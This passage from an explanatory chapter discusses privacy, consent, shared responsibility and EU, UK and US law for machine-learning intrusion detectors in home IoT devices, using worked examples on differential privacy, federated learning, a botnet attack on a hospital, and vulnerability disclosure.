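When people withhold data, the gaps in the training data are unlikely to be random. Suppose 50 of 1,000 homes have a glucose monitor. If 80% of the other homes agree to share their traffic but only 20% of the homes with a monitor do, the training data come from 760 homes without a monitor and 10 with one. The share of homes with a monitor falls from 5% of all homes to 1.3% of those in the training data. Imputation can't safely fill the gap, because the missing data would have to be estimated from the homes that did share. The detector may then raise more false alarms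 for homes with a monitor, whose residents had the best reason to keep their data private.

### Randomised response

One compromise is to collect data that are deliberately unreliable. In local differential privacy, each device randomises its data before sending them, so the collector never receives the true values. A randomising method M satisfies the definition with privacy level ε if, for any two true values v and v′ and any report r,

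P(M(v) = r) ≤ e^ε · P(M(v′) = r).

With a small ε, every report is almost as likely under one true value as under another, and reveals little.

Randomised response is the simplest example. Suppose each camera reports whether it has contacted a known botnet server, giving the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from a camera that has contacted the server as from one that hasn't, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1.

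Let π be the true share of cameras that have contacted the server and λ the share that report "yes". Then

λ = (3/4)π + (1/4)(1 − π) = 1/4 + π/2, so π = 2λ − 1/2.

If 30% report "yes", the estimated true share is 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 10%.

The randomness makes this estimate less precise. With 1,000 cameras, its standard error is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for truthful reports. Matching the precision of truthful reports would take about nine times as many cameras, which is feasible for a manufacturer with a million customers but not for a factory with 20 devices.

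Finding the infected cameras is much harder than counting them. If 100 of the 1,000 are infected, about 75 of those report "yes", along with 225 healthy ones. A camera that reports "yes" therefore has only a 25% chance of being infected, and 25 infected cameras have reported "no". (A hijacked camera could also simply lie every time.)

The operator could ask again. If each answer uses fresh randomness, a camera that answers "yes" twice has a 50% chance of being infected, and one that answers "yes" three times has a 75% chance. But each answer also weakens the owner's protection, with ε growing from 1.1 to 3.3 over three reports. A camera could instead store its first randomised answer and repeat it, which would protect the owner but leave the operator's estimate at 25%. No choice of probabilities avoids this conflict, because the method is designed to hide the fact that the operator wants.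 The method suits questions about many cameras, such as how many still run old firmware. To find one infected camera, it makes more sense to run the detector inside the home and tell only the owner.

### What federated updates reveal

Aouedi and colleagues call federated learning privacy-enhancing. That is fair because the raw data stay on the device, but the model updates depend on those data and can reveal some of them.

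In the two-feature detector, the slope of the loss for one flow is (y − t)x for the weights and y − t for the constant, where x is the flow's features, y is the model's score, and t is 1 for an attack and 0 for normal traffic. A healthy camera that contacts two addresses, both of which reply, has x = (2, 1) and y = 0.05, so the slopes are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. A server that receives an update based on this flow alone can divide the first two slopes by the third to recover the flow's exact features, 2 and 1.

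An update based on thousands of flows mixes them together, so the server usually can't recover each one this way. But it can still learn some facts about a home. Suppose a third feature is 1 for flows to a glucose monitor's manufacturer and 0 for all others. Its weight doesn't change in a home with no such flows, so if it does change, the server can infer that the home has a monitor. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues mention inferring data from a model's gradients as a known type of attack.

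Secure aggregation hides individual updates with random masks that cancel out in the total. Suppose two cameras have updates of 0.10 and 5.0 and share a secret mask of 7. The first adds the mask and the second subtracts it, so the server receives 7.10 and −2.00. The total is still 5.10, but the server can't detect that one camera sent a normal update and the other a poisoned one.

The total can still reveal something about a home, especially in a small group. Differential privacy addresses this by limiting the size of each update and adding random noise. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the total. This is the resulting error in the average for one parameter, along with the error if each home adds its own noise because it doesn't trust the server:

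| Homes | Server adds noise once | Every home adds noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.006 |

The four honest cameras in the earlier example had an average update of 0.105, so with five homes the noise would be about 40% to 85% of the signal. With 1,000 homes it would be minor. The loss of detection accuracy depends on the model and has to be measured. A long training run needs more noise because every round reveals a little more.

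The added noise also reduces accuracy most on rare cases. Differential privacy ensures that the finished model hardly depends on any single home, so the model can't learn much from an attack or medical equipment found in only one home. Those are often the cases where the detector most needs to improve.

### People who never agreed

None of these methods determines who gets to agree to the monitoring. In August 2026, the US internet provider Comcast launched Xfinity Shield, which it describes as combining cybersecurity, home and family protection in one app (Comcast, 2026). Its WiFi Motion feature detects movement from changes in the radio signals between the router and other devices. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), customers have to opt in, and Comcast executives say the feature takes no pictures and doesn't identify anyone.

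One person's consent was enough to turn on an early version of the feature, according to Comcast's instructions. Once a customer accepted the terms in an app, the app kept a list of every movement the system detected. At high sensitivity, the system could detect a hand wave. It couldn't always tell a small child from a pet. Comcast recommended lower sensitivity for homes that share walls, presumably because the system might otherwise detect the neighbours.

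The terms also affect people who never read them. The Next Web's *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors* quotes wording that lets Comcast disclose motion data without further notice in connection with law-enforcement investigations, disputes involving Comcast and court orders. SlashGear's *Millions Of Comcast Routers Are Now Wi-Fi Powered Motion Detectors* quotes narrower wording about valid legal demands such as warrants and subpoenas.

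Flechais and Chalhoub describe a principle of autonomy, under which people should be able to make informed decisions about how security technology affects their lives. The buyer's consent doesn't achieve this for everyone else in the building:

| Person | Problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Guest | May not know that anything is recording | A notice, and a guest network that keeps no history |
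| Child | A parent decides, perhaps for years | Short retention, and more say for the child with age |
| Tenant | The landlord may control the device and the account | Transfer of control when the tenant moves in |
| Employee | Refusing may cost the job | A binding rule against using security records to judge work |

A guest's phone may be infected, so a guest network that keeps no records of activity is somewhat less secure. The router can partly make up for this by blocking guest devices from connecting to the household's cameras, which doesn't require such records.

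Consent is also doubtful when the monitoring is for someone's own good. Loke (2019), in *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things*, discusses continual observation in aged care and counts the freedom not to be observed as part of privacy. A resident might reasonably accept a fall detector but refuse a record of every visit to the bathroom. An app that offers both under one "agree" button doesn't let the resident accept one and refuse the other.

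### When security protects privacy

Supporters of monitoring can reply that a home without security has little privacy, and that the detector's small intrusion prevents a much larger one. An intruder who takes over a bedroom camera gets pictures of the people in the room, which reveal far more than a list of packet sizes.

The argument is sound if the detector prevents enough harm. As an invented example, suppose monitoring does 1 unit of harm to a household's privacy each year, a hijacked camera would do 100, and the chance of a hijacking is 2% a year. A detector that stops half of hijackings prevents 1 unit of harm a year on average, which equals the harm done by monitoring. If the owner first changes the default password and installs updates, and the chance falls to 0.5%, the detector prevents only 0.25 units, less than the harm it does. Measures that don't involve watching anyone should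 therefore come first.

Flechais and Chalhoub cite a legal test, drawn from the European Convention on Human Rights, under which a measure that infringes a right must be lawful, have a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. Stopping botnets is a legitimate aim, but keeping a year of records is hard to call necessary when a week would do.

The argument also depends on how the records are used and protected, and on who benefits from the monitoring. The records must not be used for advertising, insurance or staff appraisals, or the household has accepted one intrusion to avoid another. They also need strong protection, because a security company's archive of when a million homes are empty would be more useful to a burglar than access to any single camera. The people being monitored must also be among those who benefit. If a landlord's detector keeps strangers out of a tenant's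 camera but lets the landlord see whenever the tenant is out, the tenant may have no more privacy than before.

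## Who is responsible when a device or its detector fails

A household can decide whether a detector's protection is worth the loss of privacy. But if the detector misses a hijacked camera, the victim may be someone outside the home who had no part in that decision.

Suppose the camera over the front door joins a botnet that floods a hospital's records system, and surgeons have to postpone operations for a day. The home's router runs a learned detector, but the supplier prepared its training data with a script that labelled all traffic on the camera's video port as normal, including several floods. The detector therefore classifies the new flood as normal video traffic.

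### What each party knew

In this invented case, six parties had some part in the failure:

| Party | What it knew or could have found out | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its sample software leaves remote login switched on | Switch it off by default |
| Camera manufacturer | Every camera leaves the factory with the same password | Give each camera its own password and keep fixing flaws |
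| Model supplier | Nobody had checked the script's labels | Check a sample by hand and test on separately labelled floods |
| Internet provider, which supplies the router | The home was sending far more data than usual | Set a fixed limit on what a camera can send |
| Owner | A leaflet said to change the password | Change it |
| Attacker | The flood would disrupt a hospital | Not attack |

Being able to prevent the harm is a poor test of responsibility on its own. Suppose 100,000 of these cameras each send 5 megabits per second, and the hospital's connection is overwhelmed at 10 gigabits per second, which takes only 2,000 cameras. If this owner had changed the password, 99,999 cameras would have remained. If the model supplier served 60,000 of the homes and its detector had stopped every camera in them, the other 40,000 would still have sent 20 times what the hospital could handle. Only the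 camera manufacturer, and perhaps the chip maker, could have stopped the whole flood with a single change.

Blame also depends on what each party knew. The attacker intended the harm and is most to blame. The manufacturer comes next, because Mirai made the danger of default passwords obvious a decade ago. The supplier didn't know that its labels were wrong, but it would probably have found out if it had spent an hour checking a sample of the floods. The owner had no way to inspect the model and may reasonably have assumed that a new camera was safe to plug in.

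### Why the market supplies too little security

Flechais and Chalhoub point out that the people who decide about a risk may not be the ones it affects, and that a company that underinvests in security can seriously harm others without being harmed. Economists call such harm to third parties an externality.

Suppose giving each camera its own password and years of updates costs $3 and reduces the chance of a hijacking from 4% to 1%. A hijacked camera does $20 of harm to its owner and $200 to strangers. The extra security saves the owner 0.03 × $20 = $0.60 on average, so even a perfectly informed buyer wouldn't pay $3 for it. It saves the owner and strangers together 0.03 × $220 = $6.60, more than twice its cost.

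Real buyers are also badly informed, as FTC staff found when they looked for update periods on manufacturers' web pages. A label can help inform buyers but can't make them care about the other $6, so someone has to set a minimum standard or make the manufacturer pay for the harm.

The detector has the same problem. The supplier's customers complain about false alarms, but complaints about a missed traffic flood come from a victim, such as a hospital, that has no contract with the supplier. Customers also gain little from the slow work of checking data labels.

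A risk isn't acceptable merely because it is smaller than some unrelated risk that people accept. Flechais and Chalhoub list this mistake as the "sheer size fallacy", and a manufacturer might make it by arguing that one camera contributed only 0.001% of the flood, less than many risks that people accept. The manufacturer's decision also covered all 100,000 cameras, not just one. Flechais and Chalhoub also list a fallacy of pricing, the assumption that every risk must have a monetary value. On that basis, it is fair to object to putting $200 on a share of somebody's postponed operation, but the example needs only the weaker claim that strangers bear most of the harm.

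### Individual and collective responsibility

In *Cybersecurity, Ethics, and Collective Responsibility*, Miller and Bossomaier (2024) argue that only individual people bear moral responsibility, though they can bear it jointly. Their example is a security department with three teams: one gathers intelligence about threats, one responds to attacks and one repairs flaws. Each person has a separate task, but they all aim to stop attacks, so they share responsibility for the result. If the department fails, a member who did the job well still shares responsibility for the failure, but isn't individually responsible for a colleague's mistake.

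They extend the idea to chains in which one group passes its work to another. For example, detectives establish who committed a crime, and a jury then decides whether that person is legally guilty. Neither group alone can get the guilty convicted, but both should keep that further aim in mind.

The account of collective responsibility fits a single company well but the camera's supply chain less well, because the chip maker's engineers and the person who wrote the labelling script never worked towards a common aim and may not have known of one another. A regulator or a contract could create that aim, for example by requiring the model supplier to test its detector on the actual cameras. Until then, collective responsibility is mostly something these people still ought to set up.

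Other philosophers, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, hold that an organisation can itself be responsible, but Miller and Bossomaier reject this. It makes sense to seek compensation from the organisation, because the author of the script may have left years ago, while the company still has the money and the training data. The individual account seems better for blame, because if only the company is punished, the manager who knew about the shared password and approved it may go unpunished.

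An objection to sharing responsibility is that each party can blame another, which philosophers and political scientists call the problem of many hands. For example, the chip maker says the manufacturer should have changed the sample software, the manufacturer says the owner should have changed the password, and the provider says it bought the model in good faith.

Miller and Bossomaier hold that someone who culpably fails to do a task, knowing that the joint effort will fail as a result, is individually responsible, and that there may be no collective responsibility for the failure. A manager who knowingly ships devices with the shared password therefore can't shift responsibility to the group. But the rule doesn't help much in the more likely case where several people each cut a corner and none of them expected the result.

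Each party's responsibility stays the same however many others share it. Adding a seventh careless party to the table would not make the other six less careless. The law can work similarly. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full loss from any one of the responsible companies, which then settle the shares among themselves. Assigning the duties beforehand, with a named person for each row of the table, also helps. The supplier's contract could name the person who checks the labels, and the provider could make someone responsible for acting on a warning about a flood.

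Sometimes nobody has a specific duty to act when a device or its detector fails. Miller and Bossomaier argue that when enough people need protection, the duty to help them can become a duty to set up an institution, whose staff then have new duties. A service that warns the owners of abandoned cameras would be a good candidate for such an institution.

### The AI Act and its postponement

The European Union's AI Act deals with attacks on models explicitly. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the text of the main provision, which applies only to "high-risk" systems. Their developers must do the following:

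- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and declare its accuracy in the instructions;
- make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example with backups;
- reduce the risk that a system which keeps learning will learn from its own biased outputs;
- take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples.

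Noisy sensor readings fall under the second duty. Wrong labels in the training data fall mainly under Article 10, which requires data to be as free of errors as possible. In the Act, "model poisoning" means tampering with a pre-trained component, whereas researchers in federated learning use the term for hostile updates. A hostile update would probably still fall under Article 15, which covers attempts by outsiders to alter a system's performance.

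"Appropriate" in Article 15 is hard to interpret because the article sets no minimum recall and doesn't specify whether the test attacker must know about the defence. Its meaning depends largely on the technical standards, which are late.

The bigger problem is that the detector probably isn't high-risk. In the European Commission's examples, an AI system that looks for anomalies to help run an electricity grid is high-risk, but one that monitors the grid's network solely for cybersecurity is not. If a security monitor for a power grid falls outside the category, one on a home router probably does too. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary, confirms that the Commission's draft guidelines separate safety components from cybersecurity components. This separation seems a mistake where the two overlap, since a missed intruder can cause the false readings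 that the high-risk system then has to withstand.

However, Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document about wireless equipment that classified AI cybersecurity components as high-risk. The document apparently predates the amending law of July 2026, so it may no longer be a reliable guide.

That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrows the definition of a safety component. To qualify, an AI system must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, and its provider decides what it is intended for. Being part of a regulated product isn't enough. A company could therefore avoid some duties by describing its detector as a convenience feature, though a regulator may not accept a description that contradicts how the product works.

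The Omnibus also postpones Article 15. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved by a year to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are that the technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance weren't ready.

High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption is important for equipment that lasts for decades, because a manufacturer that launches a product in November 2027 may never have to comply and has a reason to leave the old design alone. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new traffic counts as a significant design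 change, and a firm that feared it did might avoid retraining, leaving its detector less accurate as traffic changes.

### Laws on devices and compensation

Several other laws apply to connected products whether or not they contain AI:

| Law | Dates | Noisy data, poisoning and adversarial examples | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Attacks on a model probably count as exploitable weaknesses; accidental noise mostly doesn't | The manufacturer must show that the product complies |
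| EU Product Liability Directive | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Any of them, if it makes the product defective | The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link, with some help from the court |
| UK product security regime | In force since 29 April 2024 | None specifically | The manufacturer must state that the product complies |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Rules adopted in 2024; voluntary | None specifically | A manufacturer that wants the label must show that the product qualifies |

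Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a camera manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. This applies to cameras it has already sold. From December 2027, it must also fix flaws in new products throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Most of these requirements don't apply to the glucose monitor, because medical devices have their own rules.

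The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a detector that an attacker can evade. But the duty to report begins only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence of exploitation, and a successful evasion raises no alarm. Manufacturers will therefore probably report many problems with passwords but few adversarial examples.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77*, a high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act. This saves paperwork, but it protects the model only if the manufacturer's risk assessment covers poisoning and adversarial examples as well as ordinary software flaws.

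Neither law gives the hospital's patients compensation, but the new Product Liability Directive might. It treats software as a product, and a claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A patient injured by the delay could sue the camera manufacturer and possibly the model supplier. The hospital could not, because only individuals can claim. The attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.

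The patient would still have to connect the injury to these cameras. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, without which the patient would never find out about the labelling script. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. This presumption helps when a case involves a neural network, because even its developers may struggle to explain its failures.

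It would be harder to show that the detector was defective than that the camera was. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a detector to find every attack. The supplier would argue that 95% recall is good. The patient's best reply would be that the supplier had trained the model to ignore a whole class of floods, and that a simple check would have revealed this.

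The British rules are much simpler. They ban universal default passwords and require manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum length of support. They don't specify how long that support must last, so a company can comply by publishing a short period. But the password rule alone would have prevented the hospital attack as described. The American label leaves the choice to manufacturers and buyers, an arrangement that failed in the $3 example.

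### When support ends

A camera with five years of support might work for fifteen. For the last ten, new flaws go unpatched, and the detector that monitors the camera may also go out of date. A promise of "security updates" could cover the camera's software but not retraining the detector, so buyers need to know whether it covers both.

The manufacturer could keep the power to update, restrict or switch off an old camera remotely without asking the owner. Henschke (2022), in *Cybersecurity, Critical Infrastructure, and Ethics*, suggests judging such decisions by criteria that include the harm they cause, the rights they affect, whether they are reversible, and whether the decision-maker could defend them in public.

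Automatic security updates pass these tests fairly easily. They protect strangers as well as the owner, and few people install updates by hand. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to switch on automatic updates by default where suitable, with an easy way to opt out. Consent to a security fix doesn't extend to new advertising or extra data collection, so manufacturers should send those separately. They should also try each update in a small number of homes first. If an update breaks 0.1% of devices, sending it to a million homes at once would disable 1,000 devices, while a trial in 10,000 homes would disable about ten.

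A remote shutdown is harder to justify. The camera belongs to the owner, who may rely on it to watch a sick relative, and a manufacturer that disables old cameras can expect to sell new ones. The publicity test is useful here because a firm would find it awkward to announce that it was switching off working cameras to increase sales.

Emergencies can justify restricting people's rights. Henschke cites the philosopher James Nickel's point that authorities may suspend the right to free movement after a hurricane. If 100,000 abandoned cameras are flooding a hospital with traffic, cutting off their internet access for a day seems justified without each owner's consent. The restriction should leave the cameras working within the home, end automatically and come with a message explaining how to challenge it. Destroying the cameras would be unnecessary and would fail the reversibility test.

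One partial precedent dates from January 2024, when the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had obtained a court's permission to delete malware from hundreds of privately owned routers, most of which no longer received updates. Owners could undo the protective changes by restarting the router, though that left it open to reinfection. Court approval is an important safeguard because, without it, the person who decides to enter someone's equipment also judges whether the reason is good enough. Permanent shutdown should be a last resort for devices that endanger people and that nobody can restrict, and owners should receive notice and preferably compensation.

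A manufacturer could prevent some of these dilemmas by giving its code and the keys for approving updates to an organisation willing to continue the work before it stops support itself. If those keys leaked, attackers could send their own updates to every camera, so the organisation would need better security than most camera makers have.

### Publishing an attack

Security researchers usually favour publishing weaknesses so that manufacturers can fix them, buyers can avoid bad products and other researchers can test proposed defences. Secrecy also gives less protection than it seems to, because attackers may already know about the weakness. Publication can affect liability too. A manufacturer has a defence under the Product Liability Directive if the state of scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, and a published attack makes that hard to claim.

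The same paper can also help an attacker. Miller and Bossomaier call a technology dual-use only if, among other conditions, it has large-scale benefits and a single use could cause serious, large-scale harm. One of their examples is a worm that finds internet-connected trucks and drives them into crowds. They also note that testers find flaws with the same tools that attackers use to exploit them.

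By that definition, most attack research on intrusion detectors isn't dangerous enough to restrict, because it alters rows in public datasets rather than live traffic. A finished tool that hides a flood attack from the detector used in a million identical routers would be dangerous enough.

The usual compromise is to tell the manufacturer about a flaw privately, wait perhaps 90 days and then publish. Suppose a flaw affects a million cameras, and 70% install the fix during the wait. Publication then exposes 300,000 cameras instead of a million. But if no patch can remove the weakness, all million are still exposed on day 90, and the wait helps only if people used it to prepare some other protection.

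Retraining a detector on adversarial examples may stop the published attack but leave the model open to the next one. One industrial detector became resistant to PGD but remained almost useless against DeepFool. The researcher who finds an attack may also not know whom to tell. A software flaw normally involves one manufacturer, or at least a known list of them, but an attack built on a substitute model can work on detectors from companies the researcher has never heard of. If the cause is a labelling error in a public dataset, every detector trained on it may have the same weakness.

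When a weakness has no patch, it seems best to publish which kinds of model fail, under what conditions, and what else would limit the damage, such as a fixed cap on a camera's outgoing traffic. The researcher can hold back the tool that attacks a named product and share it with other researchers on request. But outsiders can't properly check a result without the details, which is why several of the defences described earlier are hard to judge. There should also be a deadline, or a company could use "no patch is available" to keep an embarrassing result secret for ever.

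Researchers can do harm before they publish anything. Flechais and Chalhoub describe ENCORE, a project that studied censorship by making people's web browsers contact particular websites without their knowledge or consent. In a repressive country, such a request could have put those people in danger. The university's review board approved the study without identifying the ethical problems in its technical details. After long deliberation, the conference published the paper with a statement of its concerns at the top. A study that tested evasions on strangers' cameras would raise similar problems, and a review board would need someone who could work out what the packets might do outside the laboratory.
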